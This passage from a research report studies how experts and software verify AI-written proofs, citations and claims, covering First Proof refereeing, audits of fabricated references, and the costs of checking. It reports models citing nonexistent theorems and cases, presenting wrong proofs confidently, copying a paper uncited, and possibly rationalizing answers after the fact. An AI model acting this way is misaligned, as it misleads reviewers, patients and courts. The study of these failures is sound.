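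As a judge, GPT-4o-mini mistakenly gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model being judged had tried and later rejected. This mistake could not occur with a single cited claim. A judge that looks for a matching step anywhere in the chain can easily miss that a later step rejects it.

Comparing a model's reasoning chain with an expert's can also penalise a correct argument for being different. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared model-written proofs with human ones and flagged 29 as wrong. Two of the paper's authors, who had mathematical training, confirmed 26 of these verdicts and overturned three. In those three, the human proof also covered cubes, which the statement didn't ask for, and the judge counted it as a gap that the model's proof left them out. The two authors saw the judge's analysis before deciding, so they may have confirmed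 some errors too readily.

### Expert referees and model-written proofs

Mathematical proofs are especially sensitive to errors, because a single invalid step can leave the theorem unproved. *IMProofBench* (2025) introduced 77 problems for testing research-level proofs written by models. Experts grade the full proofs, and software grades the answers to related questions that have a definite final answer.

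The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, so that models can't find the solutions online. *First Proof* (2026) set out the first ten problems in February without a formal grading scheme. According to Scientific American, models produced confident proofs for all ten in the organisers' own tests, but only two were correct.

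Several other attempts on these problems looked better at first than they were. OpenAI published ten proofs and initially believed its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and others analysed the proof. It still considered at least five of its other proofs likely to be correct. The AI system Aletheia submitted two proofs for problem 7 in one document. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that the first contained a well-hidden fatal error and that the second depended on the first.

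For the second batch, the organisers set up a process much like journal review. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten new problems and received 39 solutions of up to 12 pages. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June to referee them. Each solution went to two or three specialists, who did not know which system had written it. The editors then gave one of four verdicts:

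| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | a few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | a flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | no clear way to save the argument | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories. If every referee worked for both days, checking each solution took roughly a day and a half of expert time, split between two or three people.

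### How far the referees agreed

Abouzaid and colleagues describe most of the rejections as unanimous in their summaries, but they publish no agreement statistic. The referees worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

The reported disagreements are mostly about how serious a problem was. On one solution to problem 8, the referees agreed that the proof had a major gap because it relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the gap called for rejection or major revisions. An agreement rate for the four verdicts would count this as a disagreement, even though the referees had all found the same fault.

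The organisers separated minor from major revisions by asking referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without having the correction reviewed. The test is sensible, but its result depends on how much the referee trusts the imagined mathematician. Scientific American reports that some answers were borderline.

*RMA* (2026) had at least three experts judge each solution to the first batch. It counted a solution as correct only if all of them accepted it, incorrect only if all of them rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. A majority vote can override a lone referee who has a genuine counterexample, and this rule prevents that, but it also means one careless referee can leave a sound proof without a verdict.

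Even unanimous approval may be provisional. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the systems in the second batch, reports a solution to a separate open problem that three outside experts judged "likely correct", nearly the same words OpenAI had used about its proof of problem 2. The experts and the mathematician who posed the problem have since verified most of the solution while preparing a paper.

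The referees' reports also serve as a reference standard for proof-checking software. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used them for a test set of 16 proofs with 24 known errors.

### Citations inside a proof

Proofs cite earlier theorems instead of proving them again, so referees have to check citations as well as logic. In the second batch, models often worked through the routine parts of an argument in great detail but cited a source that didn't support the hardest step.

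The clearest case was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 4. It derived the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to a paper by Larry Guth, who had posed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially the result the model had been asked to prove. The solution was therefore worthless, but a reviewer who checked only whether each step followed from the last would have passed it because the inference was valid.

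The same model's solution to problem 5 had a subtler error. It cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions at a negligible set of points, but treated it as holding everywhere, as the proof required. This is the same kind of error as leaving "over 65" out of the velatran sentence, but here the missing qualifier invalidated the whole argument. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating the error.

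Two answers to problem 2 were mathematically correct but closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, down to the labels in its diagrams, without citing it. They received "minor revisions" because the organisers had told referees not to rate a correct proof any lower, however bad its citations. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that his paper was missing from the references.

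First Proof (2026) published the results for the third batch of problems on 14 October. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra among other models, solved nine and had adequate citations in seven.

The third batch also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, while a blank page or a result presented as partial scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the scoring therefore takes into account the burden of reading a wrong proof. It also advises against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

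### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can remove most doubt about a proof's inferences by writing it in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and any assumptions the proof declares, so referees don't have to look for a wrong step or agree on where it is.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the text. Suppose a paper claims that no integer x satisfies x + 5 = 3, but the person translating this into Lean writes "natural number" (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of "integer". The formal statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the paper's claim is false, because x could be −2. Lean can't detect the mismatch because the paper's English sentence isn't part of its input.

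This comparison is usually much less work than refereeing, because the expert has to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. But she needs to know the field well enough to notice when a nonstandard definition makes a hard theorem easy. A submission to First Proof's problem 10 similarly used an invented definition of the central concept.

The question became pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in which it claimed to solve open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, of which OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% come with a complete Lean proof, but by 10 October no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That check matters because Lean would accept a proof of a special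 case as readily as a proof of the whole conjecture.

OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs by then, and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for new mathematics. The number could grow as more specialists read the manuscripts, since four days was too short for most of that reading. If the 42% refers to the 372 problems, about 216 have no complete Lean proof. Refereeing those would take more than 300 days of expert time at a day and a half each, the rate in First Proof's second batch, and longer if the manuscripts run to more than 12 pages.

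### A sound chain and how the model got there

If a reviewer finds every step of a chain sound, she has shown that the written argument supports the answer, but not that the model used that argument to reach it. The model could have produced the answer first and then written steps to fit, as with post-rationalized citations.

In the clinic's case, a model might recommend velatran because it tends to favour newer drugs, then write a correct calculation showing that the switch would prevent 10 strokes. To test for this, the reviewer could raise the clinic's threshold from five strokes to 50 and ask again. If the model still recommended switching, that would show its recommendation did not depend on the calculation, although a model that changed its answer might do so for other reasons.

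A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem however the model found it. OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs, but mathematicians can check the others without them.

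## False references that passed professional review

In most of the experiments described so far, reviewers knew to look for faults. Published papers, court filings and consultants' reports show what professionals miss in ordinary work, when they have other things to do and nobody has warned them. Most of this evidence concerns references to works that do not exist, because software can search millions of papers for them.

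### Two audits of published papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the best-known audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers, covering January 2023 to February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they kept only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a PubMed identifier.

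Software looked up the record behind each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two didn't match, it applied filters to remove likely false alarms, then searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team called a reference fabricated if none of the four databases had it, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). A real paper with the wrong identifier counted only as a reference error.

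The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references checked. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 at the start of 2026. The fabricated references were usually plausible. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, but all 18 suited the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

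In the same month, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Cornell University, reported a much larger number in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three websites where researchers post papers before journals review them.

The team first searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

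Some references that still had no match were real, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any single reference as invented. They measured the share of references that had no match before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the rise since then to the models. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of the 2025 references were invented.

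By August 2025, the estimate was 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv and 1.91% for SSRN, which hosts papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

### Why the numbers differ

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the methods of the two audits. The main differences are these:

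| | *Lancet* letter | Cornell-led audit |
|---|---|---|
| References | 97.1 million, all with an identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
| Papers | biomedical, 2023 to early 2026 | many fields, 2020 to 2025 |
| What counts as invented | details don't match the identifier's record, and no database has the title | the rise in unmatched titles since language models spread |
| Databases | PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex, Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Google Scholar |
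| Result | 4,046 in about three years | an estimated 146,932 in 2025 |

The totals cover different periods and collections, but both teams used papers from PubMed Central, so we can compare their rates for those papers. In the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 0.013% of references, based on about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

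Sampling could explain much of the gap. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so Topaz's software could catch an invented reference only if a person or program had attached another paper's identifier to it. The software never checked the 23% of references without an identifier, which is where we would expect most inventions to be. The two rates would agree if about 1.1% of those references were invented:

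0.77 × 0.013% + 0.23 × 1.1% ≈ 0.27%

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and many of the excluded references are presumably books, reports and papers in journals that PubMed doesn't cover.

The definitions also differ. Topaz and colleagues required evidence against each reference before counting it, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in the share of unmatched references since 2022, whatever its cause. Language models are the most likely cause of the rise. Within arXiv, the fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44. But authors may also have started citing more works that the databases cover poorly, such as very recent preprints. Nobody can check the 146,932 citations one by one, because the figure is calculated from the difference between two rates.

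Each audit also needs a threshold for how similar two titles must be to count as a match. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. It gives each reference a similarity score and calls those below a cut-off "phantoms". It classes phantoms without dead links as probable errors in reading the text if they score 25% or more, and as probable inventions if they score less. References that score 24% and 26% therefore get different explanations, although they are almost equally poor matches.

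Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound because they checked only titles and were lenient about spelling and formatting. Their check would miss a reference with a real title and invented authors.

The databases are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar can list a work just because other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication. They count a title as real if several papers cite it consistently, so an invented reference could pass if enough authors copy it.

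### One false alarm in a thousand

Invented references are so rare that even an accurate checker would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a checker wrongly flags one sound reference in a thousand. In the *Lancet* audit, it would have raised about 97,000 false alarms. Even if it had also caught all 4,046 fabricated references, only 4% of its flags would have been right:

4,046 / (4,046 + 97,100) = 0.04

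The checkers that authors and editors can download make far more mistakes than this. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, such as a title that doesn't exist, the wrong authors or a bad link.

| Checker | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
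|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its flags were no better than guesses in this test. One reason may be that it is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences. The checkers also had difficulty extracting references from PDF files, and their databases lacked some real works. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

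Both audits used automatic filters to reduce false alarms and people to check how well the filters worked. Topaz and colleagues validated their method on 500 records and estimated that 91% of its flags were correct. If this applies to all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 of them are real works, or fewer than four false alarms per million references checked.

These false alarms would distort the early figures most. If they were spread evenly over the period, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, which is more than a third of the 2023 rate of about four but less than 3% of the early 2026 rate of 56.9. They therefore can't explain the increase, and may make it look smaller than it was.

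Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation estimated what share of the software's flags were correct, but not how many fabricated references the software missed. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, complains that the letter leaves out considerable detail about the method.

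Zhao and colleagues instead inspected many of the unmatched references by hand to learn why real works had failed to match. They then added steps to the software to fix the common causes, and used the earlier baseline to account for the real works that still failed to match.

In a smaller audit, people can check every suspicious reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers. The researchers counted a reference only if they could verify that some of its details were fabricated, so some of the other 434 may also be false.

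### A hundred citations at NeurIPS

Reviewers who specialise in AI also miss references that AI has invented. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report 100 invented citations. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place, but their table lists 53, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

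GPTZero's own staff confirmed the flags. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that the company also used the analysis to promote its citation checker, so it had a reason to report a high count. But it published each citation with the reasons for flagging it, so others can check the list.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by type and judged that 66 were complete inventions and 27 mixed real and false details. One of the mixed citations names a real paper about testing how well language models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a false one and gives the wrong conference. Under the *Lancet* letter's definition, this citation would not count as fabricated, because the title exists.

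Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of deception, and suggests that this is why reviewers missed them. This result seems to come from his method, because he gave every citation both a primary and a secondary category. He also did all the categorizing himself, so we don't know whether a second person would have chosen the same categories.

Some of the invented references may have spread from one paper to another. Ansari found one, to a supposed 2022 paper on estimating depth in images, in an early version of a different paper. Its authors later removed the reference. He suspects a language model learned the reference from the early version and repeated it, but an author could also have copied it by hand.

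Other AI conferences have had the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented citations in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. Badalova and Mayr report that the ACL 2026 organisers checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100.

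### Whether reviewers looked

An invented reference can pass review because the reviewer never read the reference list, or read it and was fooled. A reviewer who skipped the list needs more time or a clear instruction, while one who was fooled needs a better way of checking.

Apparently nobody looked at some of the NeurIPS citations. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and marked its link as still to be updated. Another listed "John Smith and Jane Doe". An expert who read either would probably have been suspicious.

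Other citations could have fooled even a reviewer who checked them. One had a working arXiv number that led to a real paper with different authors and a different title. A reviewer who clicked the link might have seen a paper and moved on without comparing the details. Ansari put only four of the citations mainly in this category but found the same feature in others.

None of these audits asked reviewers whether they had opened the references. A survey could help, although reviewers might exaggerate how much they check. An experiment would be more convincing. Journals could add an invented reference to test manuscripts and explicitly ask only half of the reviewers to check the reference list. If those reviewers caught it far more often, that would suggest the others mostly hadn't checked.

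In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz describes using an AI app to polish one of his own papers. The app added a reference to a paper that did not exist. Topaz missed it, and it passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. He had studied AI for 15 years, but he presumably didn't expect a tool for improving his prose to add a source.

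The person most likely to notice that a reference is invented is its supposed author, who may not see it until after publication. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who looks for fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

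Some published papers may also not have had a genuine review. In 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a high school student's paper that cited several works that apparently didn't exist. According to Retraction Watch, the journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. Topaz and colleagues found patterns that suggested paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. An invented reference in such a paper may be weak evidence of how carefully honest reviewers work.

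### Court filings and consultants' reports

Lawyers' references face a different kind of scrutiny, because the other side has a reason to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023, a passenger's lawyers cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and neither could the judge, P. Kevin Castel. When he ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

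One lawyer at the firm did the research, and another signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The second lawyer could have caught the mistake, because a search of an ordinary legal database would have shown that the cases were missing.

Large firms make similar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, acknowledged that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

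Researchers such as Damien Charlotin maintain databases of rulings on invented citations, but these can only include filings in which someone noticed the problem. The number of rulings can therefore rise because lawyers make more mistakes or because judges and opponents check more often. We can't use it to work out what share of filings contain an invented case.

A consultancy's client may have no opponent or referee to check the references. Ansari mentions that Deloitte's Australian firm refunded A$98,000 after delivering a government report with invented references. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem when he saw that the report credited another Sydney academic with a book Rudge had never heard of. Like Cabanac, he happened to know enough about the supposed author to be suspicious.

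### How much review stops

These records show that invented references get through professional review, but not how many of them reviewers catch. GPTZero found 53 affected papers at NeurIPS, but even a complete count would leave out those that reviewers rejected, because rejected papers don't appear in the proceedings. Reviewers may also tell authors to remove an invented reference before publication. Some reviewers do catch them, since one reader commented on Retraction Watch's article that they now find invented references every week when reviewing.

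Zhao and colleagues provide partial evidence by comparing the papers on arXiv with 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in the rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of all invented citations passed moderation, because most manuscripts did. Moderation is much lighter than peer review, and the moderators don't systematically check reference lists. They probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons.

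To study peer review, the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to their published versions. They report that journals, reviewers and authors together left 85.3% of the invented references in place.

This figure could be misleading for two reasons. It includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it leaves out any that journals rejected because of their references. Also, some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and those should survive. If 30% of the unmatched references were real and all of them survived, only 79% of the invented ones would have survived.

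Higher-impact journals don't seem to have much lower rates of false references, except at the very top. When Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by impact, the top tenth had the lowest rates and the bottom tenth the highest. Rates in between varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend. The top journals may have more careful reviewers, or they may attract more careful authors.

Papers with more authors also had fewer invented references. Co-authors may catch some of them, but small teams may also rely more on language models.

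Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, so publishers had acted on only about 45. He also said that most people assume someone is checking.

### Misquotation before language models

Scientists cited carelessly long before they had language models. Topaz and colleagues, as quoted by CIDRAP, write that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. That error rate is roughly 90 times the rate of invented references that Zhao and colleagues report for PubMed Central.

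The comparison is rough because "errors" can include anything from a minor misstatement to a claim that the source contradicts. A misspelled author's name usually delays the reader by a few minutes, but an invented trial leaves a medical claim with no evidence. The one-in-four figure also doesn't show whether people misquote sources more often than models do, because Jeong's error rates for models counted only citations with no support at all.

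In a fair test, the same experts would label cited sentences from papers published before 2022 and from recent model answers, with anything that identified their origin removed. Without such a test, we can't assume that a model's unsupported citations are worse than those long found in medical journals.

Models are much more likely than people to invent a reference. Zhao and colleagues report that in experiments between 2023 and 2025, models hallucinated 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they generated. The rates in published papers are far lower, perhaps because authors take few references from models, or because they remove most of the invented ones before submitting. The audits can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show which references came from a model.

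Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. Zhao and colleagues also consider citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim to be more common than citing an invented one. Neither audit could have detected these problems, because both stopped checking a reference once its title was found.

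## What a check costs and how the work can be divided

Judging a claim takes seconds when the supporting text is beside it, but can take hours when the reviewer has to find the evidence in the literature. Published costs per claim differ mainly because some studies had reviewers search for evidence and others did not.

### Time and money per claim

Huang and colleagues report that labelling the 944 claims in their deep research reports took more than 400 hours of expert work, at about $30 an hour on average. That comes to about 25 minutes and $13 per claim over all four rounds. The dollar figure is based on the assumption that the team's own members, who labelled 323 of the claims, cost as much per hour as the doctoral students.

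Hwang and colleagues paid their experts $31 an hour on average. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25. The work took 90 minutes when the experts also rated each report's relevance and coverage and checked the citations for five to eight claims per report. The extra 40 to 45 minutes covered 15 to 24 claims, so checking each claim took at most about three minutes. The experts judged these claims against excerpts supplied with the reports, so they did not have to search.

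*Attributable by Construction* (2026), a study of news summaries, reports the fastest checks. Three graduate students, paid $30 an hour, checked each claim against the text cited for it, without access to the rest of the article.

| Task | Time per claim | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a news claim with the exact words cited | 9 to 14 seconds | $0.08 to $0.12 |
| Compare a news claim with a cited passage | 31 seconds | $0.26 |
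| Compare a scientific claim with supplied excerpts | up to 3 minutes | up to $1.55 |
| Check a scientific claim against the literature, in four rounds | 25 minutes | $13 |
| Have DeepFact-Eval check it | not given | $0.21 to $1.16 |

None of these reviewers charged a physician's or a lawyer's rate. At an assumed physician's rate of $150 an hour, a 25-minute check of one claim would cost about $63, and checking all 200 claims in a report would cost more than $12,000.

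DeepFact-Eval's higher price, $1.16 per claim, is for checking claims one at a time with GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. Nearly nine tenths of that pays for the text the model reads. Checking ten related claims together shares the reading among them and lowers the price to $0.21 per claim. Accuracy drops from 83.4% to 76.3%, which Huang and colleagues call minor, but the entire loss is on unsupported claims. By our calculation, the cheaper version rejects only about 56% of these, compared with 76% for the full version, though it still passes 89% of supported claims. Snippet-based checkers such as SAFE cost almost nothing to run.

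### What these figures leave out

The students in the news study each received about $180 for six hours of work, but their timed judgements add up to about 3.8 hours. The rest presumably went on instructions, a practice round and pauses. Each judgement therefore cost about 24 cents, compared with 15 cents if only the timed work is counted at the same hourly rate.

Specialists cost more to find and prepare. Huang and colleagues also had to put each expert through a calibration task, build the interface and plant the test claims. Having a second expert label every claim doubles the labelling cost, and settling disagreements adds to it.

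Getting hold of sources and finding the right passage in them also takes time. In a survey reported in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 87.7% of the 203 participants named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations, 63.1% had trouble finding the supporting passage in a cited source, and 40.4% had trouble getting the cited papers. When a study gives reviewers the right passage, they skip both of these steps, so its timings underestimate how long a check takes someone who starts with only a reference.

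Prices for software checkers also leave out the cost of testing them. Before relying on one, someone has to compare its verdicts with expert labels on similar claims, and those labels cost as much as any other expert labels.

### How the effort fell by round

In the DeepFact study, the first round took most of the time, and the later rounds covered only the disputed claims. Huang and colleagues publish each round's share of the effort but not its hours, so the last column is based on the assumption that the test set took its proportional share of the 400 hours, about 263 hours.

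| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Estimated minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 621 | 65.5% | 17 |
| First agent | 361 | 21.1% | 9 |
| Second agent | 247 | 7.7% | 5 |
| Third agent | 182 | 5.7% | 5 |

The three later rounds together added about half as much work as the first, and they produced the whole gain in accuracy described earlier. They took less time because there were fewer disputes and each was settled faster. Students may have worked faster because the agent supplied evidence, or because they remembered the reports. A reviewer seeing a report for the first time would benefit only from the evidence, so she would probably need more than five minutes.

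If the students had settled only three quarters of the disputes, they would have saved roughly a quarter of the effort in the later rounds, which is only about 9% of the total, and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also had agents settle disputes between other agents. The combined verdicts were more accurate on the hidden test claims than those of the agent under review. The team therefore plans to let agents make most future updates and bring experts back once changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. This would be much cheaper, but agents that rely on the same kind of search may overlook the same evidence.

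### Checking fewer claims or fewer citations

The simplest way to save money is to check only a sample of the claims. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the report's fault rate, but the checker spends as much time on trivial claims as on central ones. Huang and colleagues instead chose claims by importance and risk.

They rated importance from 1, for irrelevant remarks, to 5, for claims without which the report's main conclusion would collapse. Each level had a quota. In their example, a batch of 40 claims would have 16 from level 5, 14 from level 4, eight from level 3, two from level 2 and none from level 1. Within each level, claims that an automated checker doubted were more likely to be selected.

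Suppose a level contains 30 claims and the checker doubts 10 of them. If each doubted claim has a weight of 3 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the doubted claims have a total weight of 30 and the others have a total weight of 20. The first draw then has a 60% chance of selecting a doubted claim, although only a third of the claims are doubted.

This finds more faults per hour, but the share of faults in the sample overstates the share in the report. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each sampled claim based on its chance of selection. They can't do this for level 1 claims, which had no chance of being selected. A claim can also matter to the reader without mattering to the argument. For example, a wrong dose in a background paragraph could harm a patient even if the report's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

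TREC saved money by having assessors judge only the first citation for each sentence, although systems could cite up to 20 passages. Thakur and colleagues explain that judging several citations per sentence on the same budget would have meant covering fewer questions, and they preferred more questions. As a result, a system could add 19 irrelevant citations after the first without losing any points. Precision and recall were also identical when every sentence had a citation, so comparing them could not show whether a system cited too much or too little.

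### Putting the supporting words beside the claim

In the news study, more precise citations made checking faster. Students needed 31 seconds on average to check a claim when the system cited a passage, 14 when another system cited the exact words, and 9 when a third cited shorter extracts. The students did not know which system had produced each claim. The order of the systems varied, so practice can't explain the difference.

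Some of the difference in time may be due to the claims themselves. The students found 68% of claims fully supported in the slowest condition and 89% in the fastest. A supported claim may be quicker to judge because the reader can stop once she has found the support. A fairer test would show the same claims with a passage and with a quotation.

The fastest system also needed about 65 seconds more computing time per summary. It saved 22 seconds per claim, so a reader had to check at least three claims in a summary to save time overall.

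The order of the evidence also matters. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), five computer science students judged 100 claims. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked the source's sentences by usefulness, and the students read down the list until they felt able to decide. In the other, they received a fixed selection of sentences.

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
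|---|---|---|
| Claims judged correctly | 94% | 74% |
| Claims left undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the gain came from fewer undecided claims. Students with a fixed selection could not ask for more when it was insufficient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. The study also counted sentences rather than minutes. Ranking worked less well when the evidence was scattered. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's ranking scored 0.94 for claims that one sentence could settle and 0.51 for those that needed three or more, which are probably more common in deep research reports.

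A quotation can also hide a problem. Suppose the invented velatran answer quotes the sentence "stroke occurred in 4% of patients on velatran and 5% of those on warfarin". A cardiologist could confirm the numbers in seconds, but the quotation leaves out the fact that every patient was over 65. To discover that, she would need a link to the full paper and a reason to open it.

### Letting software screen the claims

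Software can also check everything first and leave the expert to review what it flags. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) timed this on 36 research papers. Ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience reviewed the papers unaided, with a report from the general-purpose agent Codex, or with a report from the team's own tool. No student reviewed the same paper twice. The last column is calculated from the other two.

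| Condition | Minutes per paper | Issues found | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17 |
| With Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| With FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

At $30 an hour, an unaided review would cost $48, and one with FactReview would cost about $16, including $3.20 for the model. If the tool also runs a paper's code, its own cost rises to $14.40 on average.

The comparison favours FactReview because it counts as "issues" only doubtful claims on a reference list that started from the tool's own extracted claims. Annotators corrected and expanded the list, but students would get no credit for raising a valid problem that was not on it. The count also leaves out any wrong objections that students may have copied from the report. In a separate comparison, FactReview covered 77.2% of the confirmed issues that students had found unaided, so a reviewer who relied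 on its report alone would miss nearly a quarter of them.

*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags omissions in medical summaries with three clinicians, all co-authors of the study. Coverage of the omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the flags. But an omission apparently counted as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians themselves highlighted only 52.2% of the flagged sentences, and they also found omissions that the software had not flagged.

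Screening saves much time only if the expert skips most of the unflagged claims. The 11 people who tried the citation checker in *RefVerifier* (2026) were reluctant to accept a "Support" verdict without reviewing it, and most would also re-check a "Not Supported" verdict. Someone who re-checks both saves only the time it takes to find the passage.

### Showing the expert a verdict

Reviewing automated flags exposes the expert to automation bias. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions influenced crowd workers on a subjective labelling task, but left open whether domain experts would be less influenced.

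In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians, nearly all fully trained in dermatology, answer 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians recorded their own answer, saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

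In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. She kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where she thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where at least one source seemed to support it.

Committing to an answer first, which seemed a sensible precaution after the mammogram experiment, doesn't offer full protection, since all the physicians had done so. The numbers are small, though, and the physicians decided which sources looked supportive. One who already doubted her answer may have been more inclined to see support for another. To separate the two explanations, researchers could attach a supportive-looking source to a random half of the wrong answers.

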